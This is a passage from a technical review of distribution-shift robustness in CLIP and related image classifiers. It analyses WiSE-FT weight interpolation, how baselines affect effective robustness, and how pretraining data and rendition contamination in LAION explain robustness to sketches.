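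It is surprising that this works at all. If we train two networks from different random starting weights and average them, the result is usually no better than an untrained network. Here the fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot model's weights, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between them. Wortsman and colleagues found that for each of the six test sets and every α,

acc((1 − α)·θ0 + α·θ1) ≥ (1 − α)·acc(θ0) + α·acc(θ1)

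The right-hand side is the accuracy we would get by choosing between the two models at random for each image, using the fine-tuned one with probability α. At α = 0.5, that would give 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% under shift. The interpolated model scores 5.4 and 5.9 points higher.

Part of the reason seems to be that the two models make different mistakes. This is easiest to study when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' scores for each class. In that setting, Wortsman and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model had the larger margin between its top two classes on ImageNet, while the zero-shot model had the larger margin under shift. When the two disagreed, the averaged model's prediction matched the zero-shot model's more often than the fine-tuned model's on every shifted set except ImageNetV2. Andreassen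 and colleagues found that high-ρ models correctly classify some images that every model in their testbed got wrong. Those images made up 4.8% of the ImageNet test set. A JFT-pretrained model at its peak ρ classified 10% of them correctly, and zero-shot CLIP about 8%.

Combining two models' outputs can produce the gain without averaging their weights. Wortsman and colleagues combined the outputs of zero-shot CLIP with those of an EfficientNet-B6 that had never been part of CLIP. With three quarters of the weight on the EfficientNet, ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.5% to 87.0% and mean shifted accuracy from 62.3% to 72.9%. This method requires running two networks on every image, whereas weight interpolation requires only one.

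On six other shifts, the interpolated model at α = 0.5 beat the fine-tuned one by 1.7 and 2.1 points on two re-creations of CIFAR-10, 3.5 on satellite images from other regions, 6.2 on iWildCam's animal photographs, and 9.0 and 23.2 on two sets of video frames. The iWildCam figure is in F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, and the others are in accuracy. Performance on the corresponding reference sets fell by at most 0.3 points. Averaging in the zero-shot model helped even on the satellite and wildlife tasks, where that model alone scores below 30%. The 23.2-point gain, on the YTBB-Robust video frames, only partly reversed a loss from fine-tuning, which had cut accuracy from 95.8% to 66.5%. Interpolation brought it back to 89.7%.

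### Who chose α?

The results tables of Wortsman and colleagues also have rows for the "optimal α", which list 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet and 77.4% average accuracy under shift, but no single model achieves both. ImageNet accuracy reaches 87.1% only with an α between 0.60 and 0.70, where average accuracy under shift is between 74.9% and 76.0%. Average accuracy under shift reaches 77.4% only at α = 0.35, where ImageNet accuracy is 85.7%.

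The rows use the best α for each column separately. For the shifted columns, this means choosing α on the test sets that are meant to represent unfamiliar data. In practice, that would require labelled examples of the shift.

For this model, the optimal α has a small advantage over α = 0.5, half a point on the mean, but on YTBB-Robust the advantage is 6.3 points. The choice of α also affects how to read the paper's summary, which gives the improvement over the zero-shot model as 1 to 9 points across the five ImageNet shifts. The lower end of that range fits the optimal α, because the gain on ImageNet-R at α = 0.5 is only 0.4 points. The rows for α = 0.5 are the better evidence, although the recommendation to use 0.5 rests partly on how well it did on these test sets.

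### The gain also depends on how the model was fine-tuned

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, many times with different settings. Two ten-epoch runs, with learning rates of 3·10⁻⁵ and 3·10⁻⁶, differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under distribution shift. Someone choosing between them on ImageNet accuracy would have had almost no sign that one was much worse on other images. Tuning for ImageNet accuracy can even make a model less accurate under shift. Raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3·10⁻⁵ gained 5 points on ImageNet but lost 8 under shift.

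This matters for the main result because 3·10⁻⁵ is the default learning rate in the CLIP experiments. The gain of 8.3 points over the fine-tuned model partly measures how much damage that run did, and gentler fine-tuning would have left less to recover. For example, training only the final layer gives a model with 85.2% accuracy on ImageNet and 72.6% under shift. Interpolating from that model at α = 0.5 raises accuracy under shift by 3.3 points and lowers ImageNet accuracy by 1.5.

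A stricter test compares interpolation with the best fine-tuning run available. Wortsman and colleagues varied the learning rate and the number of epochs, stopped training early, and penalised weights for moving away from their zero-shot values. None of these methods matched the best trade-off that interpolation achieved. The only method that did was an exponential moving average, which is also a form of weight averaging because it keeps a running average of the weights during training.

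Andreassen and colleagues' earlier finding that learning rate hardly affects the rise and fall of ρ does not necessarily contradict this result. They tested a convolutional network on CIFAR-10.1, a mild shift, and compared whole training curves instead of final models. With these differences, we can't infer the result of either experiment from the other.

### Other pretrained models

The next table gives reference accuracy and mean accuracy over the same five shifts for six models fine-tuned end to end. ALIGN and BASIC resemble CLIP but were trained on different data, and BASIC comes in a medium and a large version. The JFT model is a vision transformer pretrained as an ordinary classifier. The last column shows the interpolated model that comes closest to the fine-tuned model's reference accuracy. If several tie, it shows the one with the smallest α.

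| Model | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | α = 0.5 | Matched on reference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.3 / 58.1 | 81.3 / 53.8 | 81.7 / 63.0 | 81.2 / 63.3 (α = 0.45) |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 76.6 / 73.4 | 86.2 / 68.6 | 86.8 / 76.9 | 86.2 / 77.3 (α = 0.40) |
| ALIGN | 76.4 / 74.6 | 88.2 / 75.0 | 86.3 / 78.4 | 88.2 / 76.7 (α = 0.85) |
| JFT ViT-H | 72.9 / 65.3 | 85.4 / 69.8 | 82.9 / 72.1 | 85.4 / 71.2 (α = 0.90) |
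| BASIC-M | 81.4 / 74.5 | 86.2 / 73.2 | 85.6 / 77.3 | 86.2 / 76.1 (α = 0.75) |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 / 84.1 | 87.5 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 83.4 | 87.5 / 85.0 (α = 0.20) |

At α = 0.5, all six interpolated models beat their fine-tuned versions under shift, but only the CLIP models beat both their zero-shot and fine-tuned versions on both reference accuracy and accuracy under shift. ALIGN, BASIC-M and the JFT model lose between 0.6 and 2.5 points of reference accuracy compared with fine-tuning. BASIC-L gains reference accuracy but falls 0.7 points below its zero-shot version under shift. With a smaller α of 0.20, it matches its fine-tuned version on ImageNet and beats its zero-shot version under shift. A larger α is better for the JFT model, and Wortsman and colleagues highlight α = 0.8, which gives 85.2% reference accuracy and 72.0% under shift.

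At matched reference accuracy, interpolation gains 1.4 points over the fine-tuned model for the JFT model, 1.7 for ALIGN, and about 9 for the CLIP models and BASIC-L. The gains for the JFT model and ALIGN may be smaller because Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned them with a maximum learning rate of 5·10⁻⁶, a sixth of the CLIP default, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

The JFT model has no text network to match images to captions, so Wortsman and colleagues built its zero-shot classifier by hand, finding JFT equivalents for 973 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Images from the other 27 classes count as errors for every model in that row, so comparisons within the row are fair, but comparisons with an outside baseline are less fair because ordinary ImageNet models can get those classes right. In the 2022 journal version of their paper, Andreassen and colleagues describe WiSE-FT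 as "currently limited to CLIP-style models". But the JFT result shows that the method can work on an ordinary classifier if its old classes cover the new task.

More recent papers still report the method's benefits as accuracies. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists a WiSE-FT version of CLIP ViT-B/16 that beats plain fine-tuning on ImageNet (82.5% against 81.3%), ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, but scores below the zero-shot model on the last two. These figures are within a point of those Wortsman and colleagues gave for α = 0.70, so they add little if they only repeat the earlier experiment. Later benchmarks, including one that Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024) introduced in *ImageNet-RIB Benchmark*, test robustness after fine-tuning on other data.

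### Three different claims

When a paper reports that interpolation improves robustness, it may mean any of the following.

- The interpolated model is more accurate on both the reference and the shifted test set. This takes two accuracies per model and no baseline.
- The interpolated model has a higher ρ than the fine-tuned model. This depends on how much the baseline rises between their reference accuracies, but not on how high it is.
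- The interpolated model has a high ρ. This depends directly on the height of the baseline at that model's reference accuracy.

Wortsman and colleagues mostly make claims about accuracy. Their main results tables list accuracies rather than values of ρ, which appear in the scatter plots. But the paper also defines a robust model as one with positive ρ, so its general statements about robustness depend on the baseline used to calculate ρ, even though the reported accuracies don't. Andreassen and colleagues explicitly claimed in 2022 that WiSE-FT finds models with high ρ as well as high accuracy on both test sets.

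The invented baseline from the previous section (w = 1, b = −0.6) is enough to show how differently these claims behave. Only the changes between rows matter here, because the baseline wasn't fitted to the five shifts and the sign of any single ρ is therefore meaningless.

| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | Reference accuracy | Predicted, β | Mean shifted accuracy | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6% | 64.2% | 73.4% | +9.2 |
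| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 77.4% | 68.6% | −8.8 |
| Interpolated, α = 0.5 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 76.9% | −1.4 |

The interpolated model's shifted accuracy is 8.3 points higher than the fine-tuned model's and its β is 0.9 higher, so its ρ is 7.4 higher. Compared with the zero-shot model, its shifted accuracy is 3.5 points higher, but its β is 14.1 higher, so its ρ is 10.6 lower. By this measure the interpolated model is much less robust than the zero-shot model, even though it is more accurate on every test set.

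### Is the lower ρ a real loss?

The fall may be partly due to the ceiling on ρ at high reference accuracy. The zero-shot model's higher ρ means that it does well under shift for a model that is only moderately good at ImageNet, but not that anyone should prefer it.

Andreassen and colleagues published the baseline they fitted for ImageNetV2, a line with w = 0.9225 and b = −0.4896 on the logit scale, so we can use it to compute ρ for the coin-flip model from earlier. Choosing at random between the zero-shot and fine-tuned models would give 81.4% on ImageNet and about 73.7% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 70.5% on ImageNetV2, so the coin flip has a ρ of about +3.1. The interpolated model scores 86.8% on ImageNet and 79.5% on ImageNetV2, and its ρ is +1.8. If we chose by ρ alone, we would pick the coin flip and lose more than five points of accuracy on each test set.

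### Which claims can a different baseline overturn?

Claims about accuracy don't depend on the baseline β. The interpolated CLIP model scores 86.8% and 76.9% whichever baseline is used. These claims can still fail for other reasons, such as a badly chosen α or a fine-tuning run that was worse than it needed to be.

The claim that interpolation raises ρ above the fine-tuned model's is almost as safe for CLIP. It would fail only if the baseline rose by 8.3 points or more between 86.2% and 86.8% reference accuracy, which is about 14 points for each point of reference accuracy. The slope of a logit line at reference accuracy r is

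w · β(1 − β) / (r(1 − r))

which for the invented line is about 1.5 near 86.5%. If a line predicted the same shifted accuracy at that point, w would have to be above nine for the gain in ρ to disappear. The ImageNetV2 line has a w of 0.92.

ImageNet-A is the only one of the five sets where the baseline's slope is a concern, since the baseline there rises by at least eight points for each point of reference accuracy. But the gain on ImageNet-A is 14.5 points. If the two models also differ by 0.6 points on its 200 classes, the slope would have to be about 24 to cancel that gain.

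We can avoid the question by using the interpolated model at α = 0.40. Its ImageNet accuracy is 86.2%, the same as the fine-tuned model's, so β is the same for both and cancels out when we compare them. Its mean accuracy under shift is 8.7 points higher, so its ρ is also 8.7 points higher under any baseline that uses full-ImageNet accuracy. The cancellation is only approximate if we instead measure ImageNet accuracy on just the classes in ImageNet-R, ObjectNet or ImageNet-A, because two models with equal accuracy on all 1,000 classes can differ on a subset. It remains exact, apart from rounding, for ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch, where the gains are 2.4 and 7.1 points.

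The same reasoning covers cases like ALIGN at α = 0.5, where interpolation lowers reference accuracy and raises shifted accuracy. Any upward-sloping baseline then predicts lower shifted accuracy for the interpolated model, so ρ must rise. ALIGN's shifted accuracy rises by 3.4 points and its ρ by more, partly because the model has become worse at ImageNet. The matched figure of 1.7 points is a fairer summary of how much ρ improves without losing reference accuracy.

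Claims that an interpolated model has high ρ are much easier to overturn. We can check this on ImageNetV2 with two published baselines: the line from Andreassen and colleagues for logit-transformed accuracies, and the line Recht and colleagues fitted to accuracies in plain percentages.

| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | ImageNetV2 accuracy | ρ, logit line | ρ, plain-percentage line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 70.5% | +5.8 | +5.7 |
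| Fine-tuned | 76.8% | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Interpolated, α = 0.5 | 79.5% | +1.8 | +3.4 |

Both lines are fitted to largely the same models, the best of which scores 82.9% on ImageNet, so the ρ values in the last two rows are extrapolations. Changing from one line to the other nearly doubles the interpolated model's ρ, but its lead over the fine-tuned model only changes from 1.9 points to 2.0. The fine-tuned model's ρ is zero on the logit line, which fits what Andreassen and colleagues saw on ImageNetV2 with other pretrained models. On that line, interpolation recovers only about a third of the zero-shot model's ρ.

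Andreassen and colleagues call a ρ above one point high, and they treat it as significant if it exceeds the 95% confidence intervals of the baseline models. At this accuracy those intervals extend about 0.8 points either way, so +1.8 meets both criteria. But some ordinary ImageNet models reach +1.0, so +1.8 is not far outside their range.

Changing the type of baseline model has a larger effect, as the averages over all five shifts show. The EfficientNet-B6 mentioned above scores 86.5% on ImageNet and 62.3% under shift. It had extra training data, and ordinary ImageNet models probably do no better, so against a baseline of such models the interpolated CLIP model would have a ρ of about 14 points or more. A logit line fitted to the five zero-shot models in the table of pretrained models, leaving out the JFT one, predicts 85.3% under shift, which gives the interpolated model a ρ of about −8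 points. Five models are too few for a serious baseline, but the problem is clear from BASIC-L alone, which scores 84.1% under shift without any fine-tuning. That is 7.2 points more than the interpolated CLIP model, with slightly lower reference accuracy.

The same interpolated model can look very robust or rather fragile, depending on whether we compare it with ImageNet classifiers or with other zero-shot models. On the zero-shot line, the fine-tuned model's ρ is about −16. Interpolation still raises it by 7.5 points, almost exactly as much as on the invented line.

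A different baseline is also unlikely to support the claim that interpolation raises ρ above the zero-shot model's. For the average over five shifts, the baseline would have to rise by less than 3.5 points as reference accuracy goes from 76.6% to 86.8%, or about a third of a point per point of reference accuracy. On ImageNetV2, the baseline's slope would have to be below about 0.9, but even the plain-percentage line has a slope of 1.11.

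These conclusions hold for baselines that use a single reference test set. They need not hold for baselines that use two, because two models with the same ImageNet accuracy can have different accuracies on the second set. The baseline can then predict a different accuracy under distribution shift for each model, and these predictions no longer cancel when one model's effective robustness is subtracted from the other's.

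## How much of the measured robustness comes from the pretraining data?

Weight interpolation involves no new images and no further training, so the interpolated model's ability to recognize sketches or oddly placed objects must come from the zero-shot model, from fine-tuning, or from combining the two. Ordinary models trained on ImageNet have a ρ near zero, so fine-tuning on ImageNet is an unlikely source. Zero-shot CLIP has a large ρ against the same baseline, which suggests that the robustness comes from its pretraining.

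### Which part of CLIP's training matters?

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in at least five ways. Its developers used 400 million images, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million, and took them from the web instead of collecting them for a fixed list of classes. They trained on captions instead of class labels, and used a contrastive loss, which trains on matched and mismatched pairs. At test time, CLIP classifies images using written prompts. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to find out which of these differences explains its robustness.

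To separate the effect of the captions from that of the images, they needed one set of images with both captions and labels. Many ImageNet photographs come from Flickr, so they recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written there. This gave them text for 463,622 training images, and the text contains the class name for 94% of them. They then trained a CLIP model on the images and captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image network on the same images and their labels. Both kinds of model followed roughly the same trend on most of the shifted test sets, and neither came close to the ρ of the original CLIP.

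Half a million captions may be too few to train a good text network. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the text network from the original CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, and trained only the image network from scratch. This raised accuracy but not ρ.

They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping web images but removing nearly all the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP training produces a positive ρ. They started from a network that other researchers had trained on these images without the captions, using SimCLR, which trains a network to match two distorted copies of the same picture. To get labels, they searched the captions for ImageNet class names and kept only the images whose captions named exactly one class. They then fine-tuned the network as an ordinary classifier on the remaining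 1.7 million images, 11% of the set. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% under shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. The two had similar ρ, well above that of ImageNet models.

Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred combinations of prompt templates and class names, some with random words around the class name. A few raised ρ, but only by making the model less accurate. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Guessing gives the same accuracy on every test set with the same number of classes, so adding guesses narrows the gap between reference and shifted accuracy while lowering both.

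To test the effect of the contrastive loss, they examined several models trained with other contrastive methods on ImageNet images alone, and found little or no ρ. For dataset size, they relied on an existing result instead of running a new experiment. Taori, Miller and their colleagues had found that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves the model on its trend line.

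Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution, meaning the kinds of images in the training data, explains almost all of CLIP's robustness. The caption experiments support this well, but the evidence against the contrastive loss as an explanation has a gap. The YFCC classifier was trained with SimCLR, which is itself a contrastive method, so it had both web images and a contrastive loss. The ImageNet models also had a contrastive loss, but no web images. If contrastive training improved robustness only when the training images were varied, both experiments would have given the same results. A classifier trained from scratch on the 1.7 million labelled images could have settled this, but its accuracy was too low for a useful comparison.

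Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) partly fill this gap in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*. They also worry that trends among weak models, such as those below 40% accuracy on ImageNet, may not hold for strong ones, so they limit the task to 100 ImageNet classes, on which a ResNet-50 can become accurate with far fewer images. They train on a mixture of sources with an ordinary classification loss.

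| ResNet-50, ordinary loss | Training images | Reference accuracy | Mean shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | about 1.2 million | 95.6% | 50.5% |
| Mixed sources | about 1.2 million | 90.8% | 65.5% |
| Mixed sources, more web images | about 2.4 million | 92.7% | 70.2% |

With the same architecture, loss and number of images, the models trained on mixed sources were 15 points more accurate under shift than the ImageNet model, despite almost five points lower reference accuracy. So varied data can produce a large gain without a contrastive loss. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of varied data, because the ImageNet model's images cover 1,000 classes and the others' only 100, so the mixed-source models had about ten times as many examples of each class they were tested on.

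Feuer and colleagues describe the model in the last row as comparable, in both accuracy and robustness, to a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million images. By robustness they mean average accuracy under shift, not ρ. Averaged over ten different sets of 100 classes, that CLIP model scores 85.2% on the reference images and 71.8% under shift. The comparison is rough because the classes differ, but it suggests that the ordinary classifier needed a higher reference accuracy to do about as well under shift, which would make its ρ lower than CLIP's.

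### Why does less data leave the line in place?

A random half of a dataset has about the same proportions of photographs, drawings, close-ups and cluttered scenes as the whole. A model trained on that half learns the same kinds of things less well, so its reference and shifted accuracy fall together. If data from a different source contains more drawings, models trained on it can be more accurate on drawings than other models with the same accuracy on photographs, and the whole line relating shifted accuracy to reference accuracy moves up.

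Under the invented baseline from earlier (w = 1, b = −0.6), cutting the training data might lower an ImageNet model's reference accuracy from 80% to 60%. Its shifted accuracy would then fall from 68.7% to 45.2%, and its ρ would stay at zero. If models trained on a second source followed a line with b = −0.1, one with 60% reference accuracy would score 57.6% under shift, so its ρ would be 12.4 points.

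At 80% accuracy, the second source's line gives 78.4%, and ρ is 9.6 points. The model's ρ has changed although its source has not, because the two lines are closer together at higher accuracy. Fang and colleagues write that the size of the training set doesn't influence ρ, but this is exactly true only for the source that supplies the baseline. For any other source, changing the size of the training set moves a model along the same line, which can change its distance from the baseline.

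This argument holds only if the subset is random. It is also little help in predicting what happens when someone builds a much larger dataset. Collecting 400 million images from the web usually means adding new kinds of material, so in practice size and source change together.

### What happens when sources are mixed?

Fang and colleagues had only two sources of images. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, compared six: Flickr images from YFCC, Reddit posts, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and two general web collections, one of them LAION. They trained CLIP models with the same architecture on 5 to 15 million images from each source, varying the amount of data and the length of training so that the models from each source formed a line.

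On the shifted sets other than ImageNetV2, the lines differed by source, and no source was best on every set. Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and the Reddit images gave the highest ρ on ObjectNet. LAION, Shutterstock and the other web collection were well ahead on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, all six sources gave the same line, so CLIP's positive ρ there probably comes from something that all web-trained zero-shot models share. It may be that nobody fitted them to ImageNet, so they lack the advantage that ordinary ImageNet models have on the reference test set.

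Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on a mixture of two data sources were always less robust than models trained on the better source alone, an effect they call dilution. When they trained on 7.5 million images from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the resulting line lay between the lines of the two sources, and it still did when they used all 30 million images. As they varied the proportions, the line moved smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

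Nguyen and colleagues found the same when they combined models instead of data. Averaging the outputs of a CLIP model trained on YFCC and one trained on LAION, with equal weights, gives a model on the same line as models trained on a half-and-half mixture of the two datasets. This resembles weight interpolation, especially when fine-tuning changes only the final layer. It suggests that the interpolated model should lie between the line for web-trained models and the line for ImageNet models. Feuer and colleagues plot WiSE-FT models in this position, with lower ρ than zero-shot models would have at the same reference accuracy. The comparison is limited because Nguyen and colleagues combined two zero-shot models, not a zero-shot model and a fine-tuned one.

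If every source has its own line, models from many sources need not fall on a single line. Feuer and colleagues compared more than 650 published models and report no "readily apparent" linear trend on the logit scale across models trained on widely different data. They say this makes a well-chosen baseline important, and they mostly use average shifted accuracy instead of ρ. If β is fitted to whatever models are available, it will depend partly on how many came from each source.

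Feuer and colleagues also argue that training data do not fully explain robustness. VOLO, a recent transformer, is far more accurate under shift than VGG-16, a convolutional network from 2014, although both were trained on ImageNet alone. On ImageNet-A, VOLO scores 70.7% and VGG-16 scores 19.5%. A trend line would predict some of this difference because VOLO is also more accurate on ordinary images, and ImageNet-A exaggerates gaps between strong and weak models. But Feuer and colleagues report that VOLO's gain under shift is disproportionately large compared with its gain in reference accuracy. Fang and colleagues showed that the other parts of CLIP's recipe add little, but they did not rule out gains from other architectures.

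### Do web-trained models have the test images already?

The drawings, cartoons and toys in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch differ from the images ImageNet models are trained on, but they are common on the web. A model trained on web images may have learned from the test pictures themselves, or from many like them.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million web images with captions, for near-duplicates of test images. They found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near-duplicates in LAION and 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set, whereas 0.14% of images in the reference test set have near-duplicates in LAION and 2.67% have them in ImageNet's training set. Each kind of model therefore has a small advantage on the test set that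 overlaps more with its training data.

Accuracy is also higher on test images that are more similar to the pretraining images, where similarity is how closely two images' CLIP embeddings agree. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of the test sketches with no close match in LAION, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there.

To find out how much this matters, they removed images from LAION and trained again. They started from a deduplicated version with about 200 million images. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. This removes far more than near-duplicates. They also added ImageNet's training images, so that the nearest training image to each test image would be equally similar in both datasets.

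| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned against ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned against all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Pruning against each set separately lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, even the combined pruning changed accuracy by no more than about 1.2 points. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, an ImageNet model with 68.3% reference accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The pruned CLIP model scores 44.8%, so its ρ is still about 31 points, compared with about 36 before pruning. Highly similar images can therefore explain only a small part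 of CLIP's robustness to sketches.

### Removing the whole domain

Deleting the closest matches leaves most sketches in the training data. This leaves domain contamination, which means that the training data contain the kind of image a shifted test set is supposed to hold out, even if they contain no test image. The 2023 study did not address this problem. It says that it was unclear how to draw a fair boundary around a domain such as sketches, and whether a tattoo, for example, should count.

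A year later, some of the same researchers drew one. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorts images by texture. An image counts as natural if it preserves fine texture, as a rendition if its texture is flat or simplified, as in a cartoon, sketch or painting, and as ambiguous if it mixes the two. One author labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, and the team used most of these to train classifiers to sort the rest. When two other authors relabelled 3,000 of the images, the majority verdict agreed with the original label 93% of the time.

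At the strict setting, the classifiers accept an image as natural or as a rendition only when they would be right about 98% of the time. Renditions then make up at least 7.9% of the deduplicated LAION data and at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set. LAION is also much larger, so it has about 16 million renditions to ImageNet's 5,000 or so. With looser settings, the shares are 13.9% for LAION and 1.2% for ImageNet.

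The strict setting produced two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP model from scratch on LAION-Natural and compared it with models trained on the same number of images from other mixtures. They tested on seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and on five sets of photographs. They also made cleaned versions of the test sets, because ImageNet-R, for example, contains some photographs.

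| Training data, 57 million images | Photographs | Renditions | Renditions, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

Training only on natural images lowers accuracy on renditions by 18.7 points, or almost half, compared with training on the random sample. On the cleaned sets, accuracy falls by 21.8 points, or more than half. Accuracy on photographs hardly changes.

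Mayilvahanan and colleagues show the loss in ρ only as a plot, but we can estimate its size. The two models differ by only 0.7 points in accuracy on photographs, which include the ImageNet validation images, so β should be nearly the same for both. The loss in ρ on renditions should therefore be close to the loss in accuracy, about 19 points. This is an average over seven test sets, and only two of them, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, are among the five shifts in the interpolation experiments. In the plots for those two sets, the LAION-Natural model lies much closer to the ImageNet line than models trained with renditions do.

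The strict filter also removed the ambiguous images, nearly two thirds of LAION, but their absence probably doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. The training set in the second row of the table has almost no ambiguous images either, and adding clear renditions was enough to restore accuracy. Ambiguous images may still contribute something, because renditions make up 23% of that set, against 8 to 14% of LAION. The comparison also doesn't control for which objects appear in each set, but if LAION-Natural had too few of certain objects, accuracy on photographs should have suffered as well.

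Some ability does carry over from photographs, since a score of 22% on test sets with hundreds of classes is far above chance. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found that the more natural images a model is trained on, the fewer renditions it needs to reach a given accuracy on them. Photographs seem to supply much of what the model needs, but it uses this poorly until it has also trained on some drawings.

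The ratio between the two models' accuracies stayed about the same from 4 million to 57 million training images, which is the main reason to expect a similar result at CLIP's scale. But the original CLIP was trained on 400 million images that its developers have not released, so outside researchers cannot count the drawings in them.

The result also applies only to renditions. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, the model trained on LAION-Natural has about the same ρ as one trained on all of LAION, so contamination with drawings can't explain CLIP's robustness on these three of the five shifted sets used to test weight interpolation. The web may well contain photographs like those in ObjectNet, of objects lying around in ordinary rooms, but they would be much harder to separate from other photographs than drawings are.

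### Do the two studies contradict each other?

Mayilvahanan and colleagues' measurements from 2023 and 2024 are compatible because the two studies removed different images from the training data, although the team wrote in 2024 that the new result "directly challenges" the earlier study. Counts made with the 2024 classifiers show that the 2023 pruning against ImageNet-R removed 2.4 million clear renditions and left 13.3 million. Even after pruning against all six test sets, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, down from 7.9%. It is unsurprising that the 2023 model could still recognise drawings, since its training data still contained millions of them.

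The 2023 suggestion that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better has to be dropped. The later experiment shows that, for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, diversity helps mostly when the data include renditions.

The 2023 study left open the possibility that CLIP also combines what it learns from different images. It might recognise a sketch of a dog by learning what sketches look like from sketches of cats, and what dogs look like from photographs. The experiments in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) give this only limited support. They tested CLIP models on classes that were missing from the training images in the test style. Training on more styles helped, but these models still did worse than models trained on examples of those classes in that style. Models trained on no images in the test style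 also did better than models trained on images of only some classes in it. If that holds for LAION, sketches of cats may not help much with sketches of dogs, and the pruned model of 2023 may have relied on the many sketches of dogs that weren't similar enough to a test image to be pruned.

The same experiments show that sketches and clip art are each the most useful style for learning the other. Removing only one style of drawing would therefore underestimate the effect of contamination, which is a reason to remove all renditions together, as the 2024 study did.

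### What does interpolation recover?

If CLIP learned to recognize drawings from drawings in its pretraining data, then fine-tuning on ImageNet, which has almost none, can suppress some of that ability, and averaging in the old weights can restore it. The ImageNet-R results fit this account well. For the large CLIP model discussed earlier, interpolation at α = 0.5 gains 9.6 points over the fine-tuned model, and 9.2 of these only recover accuracy lost during fine-tuning.

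Restoring old knowledge can't account for all of the gain on ImageNet-Sketch. Interpolation gains 6.8 points there, but fine-tuning had lost only 3.0, so the interpolated model ends up 3.8 points above the zero-shot one. Something learned from ImageNet's photographs must help with sketches once it is combined with CLIP's older knowledge. Fine-tuning plausibly sharpens the distinctions between ImageNet classes, which matter for a drawing of a dog breed as much as for a photograph. The improvement is real, but it isn't generalisation to an unseen domain, because half of the combination comes from a model that had very probably learned from large numbers of sketches.

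A direct test would be to take the CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural, fine-tune it on ImageNet, interpolate, and measure the gain on renditions. If interpolation mostly restores knowledge of drawings, that gain should shrink, since this model has much less of that knowledge to restore, while the gain on ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 should stay about the same. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested their models only as zero-shot classifiers, but they released the models, so others could run the experiment.

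Two other studies address the question less directly. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) scored each test image by how closely the pretrained CLIP model already matched it to its correct label. They then fine-tuned models on some styles of image and tested them on another. The fine-tuned models were almost always right on images with high scores, but could be wrong nearly every time on images with low scores. Every method they tested did poorly on the low-scoring images, including methods that average weights from one or several fine-tuning runs.

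We would expect this if robust fine-tuning mainly preserves what the pretrained model already does well. But part of the result follows from the design, because images that CLIP matches badly to their labels will include many that are hard or mislabelled, and any method would struggle with those. Teterwak and colleagues also found that the score predicts accuracy better than the presence of similar images in the pretraining data does. Evidently, having drawings in the training set is not enough if the model didn't learn to connect them with the right words.

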